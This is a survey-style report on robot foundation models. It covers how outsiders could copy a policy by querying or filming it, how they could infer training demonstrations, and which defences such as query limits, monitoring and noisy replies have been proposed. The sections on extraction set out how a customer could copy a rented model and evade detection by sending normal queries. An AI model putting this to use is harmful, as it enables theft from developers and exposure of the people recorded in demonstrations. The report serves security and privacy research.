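# Confidentiality of robot foundation models: copying policies and recovering training demonstrations

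## Robot foundation models and what their owners want kept secret

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many robots and tasks. It takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and usually an instruction in ordinary language, and it outputs the robot's next movements. Roboticists use the word "policy" for any function from what a robot senses to what it does. Early industrial robots replayed fixed trajectories, and their successors planned each motion from an explicit mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy research, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) count robots with foundation models as a third generation, able to follow open-ended instructions in complex, open-world settings.

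Most robot foundation models follow one of two designs. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a network already trained to relate images to text, so that it maps images and an instruction to actions. A world-action model predicts how the scene will change, often as video, and derives the actions from that prediction.

Robot foundation models are expensive to build, and part of the money goes on recordings of people at work, some of them in homes, hospitals and factories. An outsider may want to copy the finished model or learn what the recordings contain. How much an outsider can get depends on how the developer trained the model and who can access it.

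### From video to a working policy

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns general regularities from a very large, mixed dataset. GR00T 2, a world-action model that Nvidia introduced in November 2026, learned partly from 100,000 hours of video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, according to Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026). Nvidia has published that video, so proving that GR00T 2 trained on it reveals no secret. In the research behind Praxis-1, a world-action model from the video-generation company Runway, web video worked as well for pretraining as video of remotely operated robots, according to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026).

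Developers collect demonstrations to get the motor commands for a particular robot, which video of people does not include. A person operates the robot remotely, for instance with hand-held controllers or a matching pair of arms, while software records the camera images, the joint movements and the operator's commands. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) describes such real-world data as "scarce and expensive to collect" in the volume a general policy needs.

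A demonstration is a sequence of time steps, often several hundred. The invented record below shows one step from a household task. Field names and formats differ between datasets, but the contents are typical.

| Field | Example | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Episode and frame | Episode 1042, frame 137 | The size and order of the collection |
| Time | 4.57 seconds after the start | The operator's pace |
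| Scene camera | Colour image of a kitchen counter | The room, faces, letters, medicine labels |
| Wrist camera | Close image of the gripper and a pill box | Objects and how the operator approaches them |
| Robot state | Seven joint angles and the gripper opening | The robot's exact posture |
| Instruction | "Put the pill box in the top drawer" | The task, and something about the household |
| Action | Move the hand 12 mm forward and 20 mm down, turn it slightly, keep the gripper closed | The operator's technique |
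| Labels | Operator 07, site 3, success | Who worked where, and how well |

The network usually takes the images, state and instruction as input and learns to produce the action in the last row. A plain VLA therefore never outputs a picture, and an attacker who wants to reconstruct the kitchen has to infer it from movements or from the model's internal values. A world-action model that also outputs its predicted video offers a more direct route.

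The standard training method is behaviour cloning, in which the developer adjusts the network until its output matches what the operator did. Training minimises the sum of −log π(*a* | *o*, *l*) over all recorded steps, where *o* is the observation at one step, *l* is the instruction, *a* is the recorded action and π(*a* | *o*, *l*) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. This objective favours only the recorded actions, so the network may fit its training records better than similar records it was not trained on. This matters for privacy because an outsider can look for that difference.

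In the last stage, fine-tuning, the developer or a customer continues training the model on a small set of demonstrations from one robot, one site or one job. Docca reports that GR00T 2 averaged 71% success across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* reports that moving that model to a completely new robot takes fewer than 200 examples. For its 2025 predecessor, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a new task took 50 to 100 demonstrations. Customers like small sets because they are cheap, but they are a problem for confidentiality. Each recording in a set of five supplies a fifth of the data, and training usually passes over it many times, so the model probably retains more about each recording than a model trained on a million of them would. The fine-tuning set is also the part of the training data most likely to be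 proprietary, since it shows a company's production line or a family's kitchen.

### Tokens, flows and chunks

Models express actions in two main ways, and the choice affects what an attacker can measure.

Some models output actions as tokens, the discrete symbols in which language models produce text. A common scheme divides the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and treats each bin as a symbol. Moving the hand 12 mm forward might become symbol 151. The model assigns a probability to every symbol before it picks one, so anyone who can see those probabilities can tell how likely the model was to produce a given recorded action.

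Other models use flow matching, which produces continuous numbers. Training mixes a recorded action *a* with a random vector *z* as *x* = *s a* + (1 − *s*) *z*, with *s* between 0 and 1. The network receives *x*, *s* and the observation, and learns to predict the direction *a* − *z* that leads from noise to the action. To generate an action, the model starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps, perhaps ten, in the directions it predicts. This process does not directly give a probability for each action. An outsider with a recorded demonstration can still feed in its images and measure how far the generated action is from the recorded one, though the distance varies somewhat with the random starting noise.

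Either kind of model can respond to a query with an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 actions covers one second of movement. Each query then returns 50 actions instead of one, which helps someone trying to copy the model.

### Four things to protect

The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Anyone who has them can run the model, modify it and study it at leisure. If they are stolen, the developer bears most of the loss. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion for Physical Intelligence, whose main product is robot models. That figure covers staff, plans and expectations as well as the weights, but without revenue the company has little else to justify it. Customers also lose if the stolen weights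 were fine-tuned on their demonstrations.

A rival can profit from a model's behaviour without having its weights by training its own network, a surrogate, to act in the same way. This is the usual form of policy extraction. The developer then loses licence fees, and a manufacturer that spent months teaching a robot to seat a cable loses its lead. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of machine learning in general, Wang and Luan (2026) classify copying a model and recovering its training data as separate attacks, but note that a successful copy can help an attacker recover data and design inputs that make the original fail.

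Attacks on the demonstrations differ in how much they reveal. With membership inference, an attacker learns only that the developer trained on a particular recording. With reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of a recording they did not have. Either can expose a trade secret of the company that paid for the collection. The people on camera may lose considerably more, because footage from a ward or a bedroom cannot be replaced the way a leaked password can. Their interests do not always align with the company's, since a worker who never agreed to the use of a recording may want membership inference to succeed as evidence that the developer used it.

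The last category is facts about people, which can leak even when no images do. A policy adapted to one user may put the mugs where that user likes them, so a visitor who watches the robot can learn that preference. Such leaks harm the user the robot serves or the operator whose habits it reproduces, and the developer may hardly notice.

Employees with access can also take all four. In June 2025 Tesla sued Proception, a maker of robot hands, and its founder Jay Li, who had worked on Tesla's Optimus humanoid; Fortune (2025) quotes the filing's accusation of trade secret misappropriation. The complaint alleged that Li, who had worked on hand sensors, downloaded Optimus files to two personal phones in the weeks before leaving, according to OODA Loop's *Tesla Sues Ex-Optimus Engineer Alleging Theft of Robotic Trade Secrets*. Popa (2026) reported in June 2026 that Li had settled the case, in *Ex-Tesla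 Optimus engineer settles trade secret lawsuit and raises $11M*. The dispute concerned an employee's access to files, not queries to a model, so defences against queries would have made no difference.

### Access levels and current models

An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can read every internal value as the model runs. With black-box access, the attacker can submit images and instructions and see the generated actions, but not the internal values. An attacker limited to physical observation can only watch or film the robot, and can neither choose nor read the model's inputs. Gong and colleagues add a "gray-box" level for an attacker who sees some internal signals, such as the scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, but have no separate level for physical observation.

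At the end of 2026, several strong models are open to anyone. Runway released Praxis-1 on 11 November under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, with code for running and fine-tuning it. The model has 27 billion parameters and can run on data-centre processors or on a computer mounted on the robot. Runway ranks it first among world-action models on one public leaderboard, with 46.2% success over 1,200 simulated episodes. Xiaomi open-sourced a model in August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Nvidia describes GR00T 2 as open, and Physical Intelligence has put two earlier models, π0 and π0.5, on GitHub.

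Physical Intelligence keeps the weights of its latest models and gives customers black-box access. Since October 2026, customers have been able to upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run the result over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company therefore receives the customer's demonstrations and, while the robot works, a stream of what the robot sees. Most of the deployments the company showed at launch ran this way.

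Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 falls between these arrangements. It runs on the robot without a network connection, and the company has offered it to selected testers. A tester is meant to have black-box access, but the weights are stored in a machine on the tester's premises, and only that machine's protections prevent their extraction. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA on 10 November. Gong and colleagues list the first model in the same line as closed.

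Whatever the arrangement, a robot that works in front of other people is open to physical observation.

When a robot foundation model's weights are public, nobody needs to imitate it because anyone can download it. Publication also gives everyone permanent white-box access, which allows the strongest available attacks on the training data. If the model was trained on private demonstrations, which are more sensitive than the model itself, their secrecy then depends on how little of them the model retained. Companies commonly fine-tune an open model on their own recordings and keep the result private. Copying is then worthwhile again, and probably easier, since the attacker may already know the architecture and starting weights and has to recover only what fine-tuning changed.

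### Scoring an attack

Research on membership inference reports two numbers, one of which is the AUC. The attack gives each candidate recording a score, which is higher if the recording looks more like a member, meaning one that the developer trained on. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Suppose four members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four non-members score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are 16 ways to pair a member with a non-member, and the member scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

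In practice, an attacker picks a threshold and labels everything that scores above it a member. With a threshold of 0.75, the attacker correctly labels two of the four members and mislabels no non-members, which is a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero. With a threshold of 0.55, the attacker correctly labels three members but mislabels one non-member, which raises the true positive rate to 75% and the false positive rate to 25%.

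The AUC can hide the most important difference between two attacks, which is how many members each identifies at a low false positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. An attack that recognises 100 of the members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of 0.55, which looks close to useless. Yet at a false positive rate of 1% it catches about 109 members, including the 100 it recognises with certainty. An attack that instead recognises 100 of the non-members with certainty and guesses about the rest also has an AUC of 0.55, but it catches only about 11 members at the same false positive rate.

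Low false positive rates matter because members are often rare. If an investigator checks 100,000 recordings and a developer used 100 of them, a false positive rate of 1% produces 999 wrong accusations. The better of the two attacks would correctly identify only about 11 of the 100 recordings used.

### A thin literature

Research on these losses is sparse. Gong and colleagues screened 290 candidate papers and classified 96 that they had gathered up to June 2026. Their overview of work on the foundation model itself lists 25 studies of security risks, such as hidden triggers, malicious instructions and misleading images, but only five of privacy risks. It also lists seven studies of security protections and three of privacy protections.

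Among the five entries, Hu and colleagues tested membership inference on general vision-language models, which need not control a robot. Peng and colleagues applied the method to VLAs, and theirs is the only entry to test whether an outsider can identify a robot policy's training demonstrations. Christie, Parekh and Losey examined what a personalised policy reveals about its user. Zhan and Moore found that individual surgeons could be identified from a surgical model's internal values. The remaining entry, TidyBot, is a practical household robot that learns where its owner keeps things. It is listed as an example of a system that stores private preferences. None of the five reconstructs a demonstration. Of the three protective measures, two keep data on local devices during training and the other locks personal behaviour behind a key.

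Gong and colleagues do not include policy extraction among their attack categories. Their search may partly explain this, because the example search terms they give include membership inference but not model stealing, and they describe the collection as representative, not exhaustive. They also left out models that generate future states of a scene. The world-action models of late 2026 are closely related to those models, and their privacy is correspondingly less studied.

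A second survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), has a similar emphasis. It collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to mid-August and found the attacks concentrated on robots' perception and on the interfaces that carry their actions. It defines an attack surface as the first point where an adversary makes some part of the system untrustworthy. An attacker who only sends a policy ordinary queries and records its outputs corrupts nothing, and so fits that definition poorly. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers on a threat measures researchers' attention, not the likelihood of an attack.

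Gong and colleagues observe that protections for the model often assume access to its weights or training process, while deployed robots increasingly depend on closed services. A hospital that rents its robots' policy over the internet may have the most to lose from a leak, but it cannot retrain the model to prevent one.

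## Copying a policy by querying it

When a company rents out a robot policy over the internet, the customer's robot repeatedly sends images and an instruction, and the policy returns actions. The customer can save every pair of inputs and actions. Functional extraction means training a surrogate on enough of these pairs to imitate the original policy.

Researchers who study other attacks on VLAs already assume this kind of black-box access. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) covers visual patches that push a robot towards actions the attacker chooses, and in one of its settings the attacker sees only the predicted action sequence. Someone copying the policy would also need only that output from the interface.

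### What counts as a copy

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) studies reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It distinguishes two aims of copying. In accuracy extraction, the surrogate has to earn about as much reward as the target, which for a robot usually means completing tasks about as often. In fidelity extraction, the surrogate has to choose the same actions as the target, including its mistakes.

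A surrogate can match the target's success rate without copying its behavior. Suppose the target picks up mugs by the handle and the surrogate picks them up by the rim, and both succeed 95% of the time. The surrogate is good enough for a rival who wants to sell a mug-handling robot, but not for an attacker who wants to use it to test inputs meant to make the target fail. Conversely, a surrogate that agrees with the target on 99% of actions may fail every time if the remaining 1% includes the moment when the gripper closes. Chen and colleagues found that policies trained separately with the same algorithm in the same environment could behave very differently, so equal performance is weak evidence of copying.

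Neither aim requires the target's actual weights. Queries can reveal the weights of very simple models. *Imitation Privacy* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. With *p* inputs there are *p* + 1 unknown numbers, and each returned probability supplies one equation, so *p* + 1 queries are enough to solve for them all. The weights of large networks are harder to recover because, as Chen and colleagues point out, different weights can produce identical outputs, and some units never affect the output.

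Developers also copy their own models through distillation, in which they train a small "student" network to reproduce what a large "teacher" does, usually so that it will run fast enough on a robot. The training closely resembles extraction, but the developer has permission and far more to work with. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (Dao, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) trained a student on the original demonstrations while aligning its internal values with those of a world model, without using the teacher's actions. An attacker with black-box access has the actions but not the demonstrations or the world model's internal values, so they could not use this method. Distillation from a teacher's actions is a better guide to what an attacker could do.

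### The target as demonstrator

In imitation learning, a learner sees what an expert does in various situations and learns to do the same. Behaviour cloning is the simplest version. Extraction is imitation learning with the target policy as the expert. The training objective is the same whether the recorded actions came from a person or a network.

Chen and colleagues state the connection as a theorem. Suppose an attacker has an imitation algorithm whose surrogate stays within an expected distance ε of the target, where distance means the difference between the two policies' action probabilities over a sequence of states. Let *t* be the expected number of steps at which their actions differ. The attacker can then produce a surrogate whose total reward is within δ of the target's and whose actions are within ξ of the target's, on three conditions:

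- The attacker's learner searches the same class of policies as the target's.
- The largest reward available over *t* steps is smaller than δ.
- ε is no larger than ξ. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but the proof needs this direction. The experiments set the two equal.)

The proof relies on the fact that rewards can differ only where actions differ. If the policies disagree at two steps on average and no step is worth more than one point, their average totals differ by at most two points.

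The theorem compares both policies on the same list of states, but when a robot is running, each action changes what the camera sees next. If the surrogate knocks over the mug at step 12, it spends the rest of the episode in a scene that the target would never have produced and that the attacker may never have recorded. The theorem gives no guarantee about the surrogate's behavior in that scene.

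### How small errors add up

A separate line of theory deals with this drift. Suppose the surrogate has a probability *e* of choosing wrongly at each step, measured on situations that the target encounters, and loses one point for each bad step. In the worst case, the surrogate never recovers from its first mistake, so it loses *T* points if that mistake comes at the first of *T* steps, *T* − 1 if it comes at the second, and so on. The expected number of points lost is at most *e*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or roughly *eT*²/2, and this bound is usually rounded up to *eT*².

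With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 points out of 100. The exact worst case is about 4.9 points, because the surrogate makes at least one mistake in about 9.5% of runs and loses half the points in those runs on average.

Interactive correction reduces this loss. The learner trains a first surrogate, lets it act, records the situations it reaches, asks the expert what to do in each, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this procedure in 2011 and showed that the loss can fall to the order of *eT*, with *e* now measured on situations that the surrogate reaches. In the same example, *eT* is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points. The gap widens for longer tasks, and at 520 steps *eT*² is about 270 points while *eT* is about 0.5.

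The smaller bound depends on mistakes being easy to repair. If the expert could take over after any wrong step and lose only about a point, the total loss grows in proportion to *T*. If the wrong step makes the robot drop a glass on the floor, the expert's advice comes too late and the larger bound applies again.

Interactive correction is tedious for human experts, who have to say what they would have done in thousands of frames from someone else's failing attempt. An attacker with query access can get these corrections from the target policy as easily as any other output. The attacker can therefore use a training method that is often impractical with human demonstrators, provided there is a simulator or a robot on which the surrogate can make its mistakes. An attacker who can only film the target at work cannot use this method, because they cannot query the target.

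### Experiments on small policies

The first experiments used tasks far simpler than household robotics. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) used CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. They trained target policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms and imitated each from 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 recorded steps. They assumed the attacker had a replica of the environment and could observe the target's rewards perfectly.

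Behzadan and Hsu wanted the copies for sabotage, so they judged them by how well they helped attack the original policy. They searched for small changes to the input that altered a copy's action, then tried the same changes on the original. For one target, about 175 changes per 500-step episode succeeded when the copy was made from 5,000 steps, but only about three did when it was made from 1,000. For another target, the same reduction in steps lowered the number only from 174 to 75. The copies were useful for attack even though they had not trained for long enough to balance the pole optimally. In a second test, an adversary trained with the help of a copy lowered the original's score by about 490 points per episode by disturbing an average of only six to eleven inputs.

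Chen and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the attacker doesn't know the target's training algorithm and starts by guessing it. They trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from each policy, and trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. In Cart-Pole, the classifier was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its lowest accuracy was 54%, for the ACER algorithm.

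The attacker then trains the surrogate with generative adversarial imitation learning. One network acts in the environment while a second is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the target's, and the first is trained to make the two harder to distinguish. Chen and colleagues tested this step only in Cart-Pole. In the run they show, with the right algorithm family, the surrogate matched the target's reward by the second round of training. For a target trained with the PPO algorithm, the surrogate's action probabilities were also very close to the target's on 97% of states.

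The attack mostly failed when the attacker used the wrong algorithm family. When the target was trained with ACER and the attacker used PPO, the copy never reached the target's reward. Unstable training is the more likely cause, since Chen and colleagues had to repeat it until a good copy appeared. They conclude instead that the attacker must identify the algorithm first, which fits their theorem's condition that both learners search the same class of policies. But by default, the PPO and ACER networks both had two hidden layers of 64 units, so a PPO network could probably have represented the ACER policy. Most robot foundation models learn from recorded actions without any reward, so this failure is a poor reason to expect them to be hard to copy.

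### Stealing without the environment

Both of those attacks let the surrogate train in the target's environment. In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) instead consider an attacker who can query a control policy but has no access to its environment and does not know the range of its inputs.

Outsiders will find a policy much harder to copy if they do not know the normal range of its inputs. A control policy may take a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and an outsider cannot tell whether the third number normally lies between 0 and 1 or between −300 and 300. Queries far outside the normal range still produce actions, but for states the machine never enters.

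Stealthy Imitation searches for the realistic inputs and trains the surrogate at the same time:

1. The attacker guesses how the inputs are distributed, draws queries from that guess and records the target's actions.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the results by behaviour cloning.
3. A further network, the reward model, learns to tell the target's responses from the surrogate's.
4. The attacker shifts the guess towards inputs on which the two are easy to tell apart, and starts again.

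The last step works because a policy is harder to imitate on the inputs it normally receives. A controller makes its fine adjustments in that normal range. When it gets absurd inputs, it often pushes its motors to their limits, which is easy to copy. Zhuang and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed earlier attacks that also start without data.

They do not cover policies that take images, and the method would not extend to them easily. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Drawing each number from a bell curve produces static, and modest adjustments to the curve will not produce a realistic image of a scene such as a kitchen.

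An attacker who lacks suitable images can make them. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), a dissertation, describes an attack on medical models that take both images and text. The attacker has no medical images, so the method alters ordinary photographs until they suit the medical model. Another attack repeatedly revises the prompts for an image generator so that its pictures come closer to the target's training data. Given these results, a lack of camera footage probably would not protect a VLA for long. However, the attacks do not involve control. A medical model's answer does not change the next image it receives, so the surrogate cannot drift.

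### What an authorised copy can achieve

In *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation*, Shi, Zhang and Lu (2026) used their method, VLA-AD, to distill OpenVLA-7B, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, into a student with 158 million. OpenVLA-7B is an open model, and nobody was trying to prevent the copying. They tested both models on three task suites from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks with demonstrations.

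They ran the teacher in the simulator, kept only the episodes in which it succeeded, and recorded its action for every frame. A general vision-language model then wrote a short description of each frame, such as that the gripper was closed and carrying a bowl towards a plate. The student learned to predict the teacher's actions from the images, instructions and descriptions. A second part of the training withheld the descriptions so that the student would learn to act without them, and at test time it ran without the teacher or the vision-language model.

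| Policy | Object tasks | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, the teacher | 62.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Student without descriptions | 62.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| Student with descriptions | 62.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

Each policy attempted 200 episodes per suite. With 600 episodes in total, chance could move the difference between two means by about five points, so the student and its teacher are statistically indistinguishable. The comparison also favours the student somewhat, because Shi and colleagues picked the best-scoring value of one training setting separately for each suite. The teacher, OpenVLA, also scored below its published results, which average 84% on the same three suites in the figures Dao and colleagues quote. Shi and colleagues tested both models under their own protocol, so the comparison is fair in that respect,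 but the student matched a teacher that was performing unusually poorly.

The evidence was stronger with a second teacher, π0.5. With the same training settings, the student averaged 94.5% and the teacher 90.5%. The student without descriptions also beat the teacher, reaching 92.8%. A student can outperform its teacher partly because it trains only on the teacher's successes. The two teachers differ in design from each other and from the student, but this did not prevent copying, whereas mismatched algorithms had prevented it in Cart-Pole.

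The student was a much worse copy when judged by fidelity. VLA-AD uses the 256-bin scheme for each of an action's seven numbers, and on held-out frames from the OpenVLA episodes the student picked the teacher's exact bin only about 64% of the time. If the seven numbers were independent, it would have matched the whole action in about 4% of frames. Choosing a neighbouring bin counts as an error but moves the hand by almost the same amount, so most of these errors probably did no harm. With a 36% error rate, the *eT*² bound would predict total failure, but the bound describes the worst case and is informative only when *e* counts errors that matter.

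### Would it work for an attacker?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that extracts a VLA by querying it, and the survey by Gong and colleagues also doesn't cover policy extraction. The argument that it would work relies on distillation, but an attacker may lack much of what Shi and colleagues had, and how much depends on who the attacker is.

| Resource | Authorised distillation | Customer with a robot | Outsider with only an account |
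|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images | From the simulator | From the robot's own cameras | Borrowed or generated |
| The target's actions | Unlimited | As many as the robot needs to work | As many as the provider allows |
| A check on success | Automatic | Visible on the spot | None |
| Somewhere for the surrogate to practise | The same simulator | The same robot, with a risk of damage | A different robot or a home-made simulator |

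The customer's position is much closer to the developer's than to the outsider's. A factory that rents a model from a provider such as Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned on the factory's own demonstrations, already owns the robot, the parts and the demonstrations, and it collects more labelled examples every working day. Its motive for copying the model would be to stop paying for it. A surrogate would need to handle only that factory's tasks, so distillation in a narrow setting like LIBERO is a reasonable guide to whether it would work, although Shi and colleagues did not test their student model on a real robot.

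The number of queries would probably not be an obstacle. Shi and colleagues trained on about 81,000 frames per suite, or about 8,100 for each of its ten tasks. OpenVLA took 0.262 seconds per step on their hardware, so producing that many actions takes just under six hours. A robot that queries the model at this rate makes about 110,000 queries in an eight-hour shift. The other steps also required few resources. The descriptions cost about $7 per suite, and training a student took about 22 hours on one graphics processor.

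A rival who wants the model's general ability would have to copy many tasks. At the same rate, copying 1,000 tasks would take about 8.1 million queries, or 25 days of one robot's continuous use, which is feasible for a company. The rival would also have to stage all 1,000 tasks with real objects, in enough variety that the surrogate could work beyond one table in one room. This staging is much of the work of collecting its own demonstrations. Querying the target would still remove the need for human operators, whose time is a large part of the cost of collecting demonstrations.

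LIBERO is also a poor test of whether stealing a policy is worthwhile, because its demonstrations are public. Dao and colleagues' student model reached 95.3% across four suites before any distillation. An attacker interested in those tasks would do better to train on the demonstrations than to copy OpenVLA. Extraction is worthwhile when the target learned from recordings the attacker cannot get, so a convincing experiment would have to withhold those recordings from the attacker.

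### Measuring how close a copy has come

Xian and colleagues propose a measure called imitation privacy. For a single task it is

ρ = E[*L*(*f*′(*x*), *f*(*x*))],

where *f* is the owner's model, *f*′ is the copy, *L* is a measure of the gap between their outputs and E is the average over future inputs *x*. The full definition also averages over the tasks that the owner might take on. One choice of *L* is the squared difference between the outputs divided by the square of the owner's output. A perfect copy then gives ρ = 0, which means that the owner has no privacy left, and a useless copy that always outputs zero gives ρ = 1. If the target moves a hand 20 mm and the copy moves it 18 mm, that step contributes (2/20)² = 0.01.

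When a robot holds still, its output is near zero, and dividing by it makes a trivial difference look enormous, so a fixed scale for each joint would work better. The choice of inputs matters more, because the score includes the drift that ruins many copies only if it is averaged over situations that the copy encounters, rather than those that the target encounters. The score also applies to only one attack. A high ρ against a clumsy attacker doesn't guarantee a high ρ against a better one, so Xian and colleagues extend the definition to the best attack in a class.

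Imitation privacy differs from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a procedure's output. Xian and colleagues show with two examples that neither implies the other.

In one example, an owner adds random noise to every data point before releasing the data, which satisfies a form of differential privacy. A competitor who knows how much noise the owner added can correct for it. For a straight line fitted through the origin, the slope is the average of *xy* divided by the average of *x*². If those averages are 8 and 4, the slope is 2. Noise with variance 4 raises the second average to 8 and lowers the estimated slope to 1, but the competitor can subtract the 4 and get 2 again. With enough data, the copy becomes as good as the original, although each record stays hidden.

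In the other example, which shows the reverse, the owner publishes one column of the data unchanged. This removes all differential privacy for that column, but a competitor who has only one of several inputs still cannot reproduce the model accurately.

Both examples concern simple regression, but the same reasoning applies to robots. Differential privacy hides what is peculiar to one record, while someone copying a policy wants what the records have in common. A hospital that fine-tunes a policy with differential privacy may protect a patient who appears in one demonstration without preventing someone from copying the skill that all the demonstrations taught.

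### Limiting, watching and altering the replies

The defences that researchers have proposed against copying by query come almost entirely from small reinforcement learning problems.

A query limit has to allow an honest customer's robot to do its normal work. On the figures above, one shift of that work yields more examples than Shi and colleagues used for a suite of ten tasks. Sending shorter action chunks does not help, because the robot then queries the model more often and its owner gets the same number of actions. Limits can still stop an outsider who has no robot and wants millions of replies quickly. They also make interactive correction harder, since it requires queries beyond those used in normal work.

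A provider can monitor for customers whose queries do not resemble those of a robot at work. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence, but in the same paper they argue that it would miss their attack, which sends only normal states. The objection is strong for a customer who simply saves the replies, because that customer's queries really are normal. Interactive correction might leave a trace, such as many frames from failed attempts, but a legitimate customer's robot that often fails would produce similar frames. Monitoring also requires the provider to see the queries, so if the model runs offline on the robot, as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 does, any monitor has to run there too.

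Stealthy Imitation is easier to catch because it begins with inputs that no real machine would produce. Zhuang and colleagues propose answering invalid inputs with random actions, and they report that this greatly weakened the attack. Unlike an error message, a random action doesn't reveal where the valid range ends. But it is dangerous to send one to a real robot with a faulty sensor, which ought to stop. With camera images, the provider would first have to decide what counts as invalid. This is difficult because a strange image may come from an attacker or from a robot in a dark kitchen.

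Another approach is to alter the replies to valid queries. Withholding the model's probabilities achieves little, since Chen et al. and Shi et al. both copied policies from actions alone. Behzadan and Hsu suggest choosing at random among actions whose expected loss is below a set limit. They did not test the idea, and the inequality in their pseudocode is reversed, so the pseudocode would select actions whose expected loss is above the limit.

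An attacker can average out random noise added as a defence. If the provider adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 4 mm to each movement, an attacker who sends the same query 16 times and averages the replies reduces the standard deviation to 1 mm. A surrogate trained to minimise squared error does much of this averaging without repeated queries. The honest customer's robot, however, has to carry out every noisy action, and researchers studying membership inference have measured a drop in task success from such noise.

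VLA-AD provides some evidence, from a simulated robot, that a modest amount of noise in the teacher's actions does not prevent a good copy. The teacher, OpenVLA, sometimes told the gripper to open and close again within a frame or two for no visible reason, and about 3% of its gripper commands were faulty in this way. In one episode, Shi and colleagues counted 27 such reversals in 240 frames, while the student produced one when shown the same frames. They credit the written descriptions for this improvement, and an attacker could buy those too. Errors deliberately designed to mislead a copier might be a better defence than these accidental ones.

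In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) train a group of policies that all perform nearly optimally but whose combined demonstrations are useless for cloning them. For example, one policy might always pass a post on the left and another always on the right. Either gets the robot to its goal, but a surrogate that averages them drives into the post. Zhan and colleagues show that such groups exist, and they find them by optimising the owner's policies to perform well while making the policy an observer would learn from them perform badly.

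Their guarantee assumes a particular kind of observer, and copying methods have changed since 2020. A surrogate that uses flow matching can represent both routes around the post and pick one. If it also outputs its actions in chunks, it is less likely to switch routes partway. To use the defence, a provider would have to train and maintain several versions of a large model, each good enough to sell, and nobody appears to have tried it with a VLA.

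## Copying a policy by watching the robot

In late 2026 a robot in a French industrial laundry worked an 18-hour shift, picking white towels from a heap and folding them. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the robot's maker, Gobano Robotics, claimed a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's pace. If a visitor left a phone on a shelf to film the whole shift at 30 frames a second, it would record about 1.9 million frames. Unlike querying the policy, filming leaves no trace in the owner's logs, and no provider can limit it.

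### What a film leaves out

The laundry-folding policy in *ALOE* (2026) receives images from a camera on each wrist and one on the head, 32 readings of the robot's own state and the prompt "Fold the t-shirt". It outputs 50 actions at a time, each made up of 14 numbers, and the robot carries out five of them before the next query. A customer who queries such a policy over the internet can save all of these inputs and outputs, whereas the visitor sees the robot only from the outside, from one viewpoint.

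The missing wrist views matter least. A rival can build a robot that uses external cameras instead, and it may do well. *FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy using one external camera with depth sensing succeeded in 70.8% of trials, compared with 52.1% for π0.5 with a wrist camera. However, both policies had trained on robot recordings that included actions, so the result doesn't show how well a policy can learn from film alone.

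The missing instruction matters little when the robot has one job, because anyone can caption the video "fold the towel". A household robot that switches between tasks would be harder to copy, because the copier has to caption every clip and may miss conditions in the instruction that had no visible effect during filming.

The visitor also can't choose what the robot faces. The film shows white towels but no fitted sheets. It probably shows the robot recovering from some of its own mistakes, because Gobano describes noticing and correcting mistakes as a core part of its system. But the surrogate will make different mistakes, and the visitor can't query the target for corrections.

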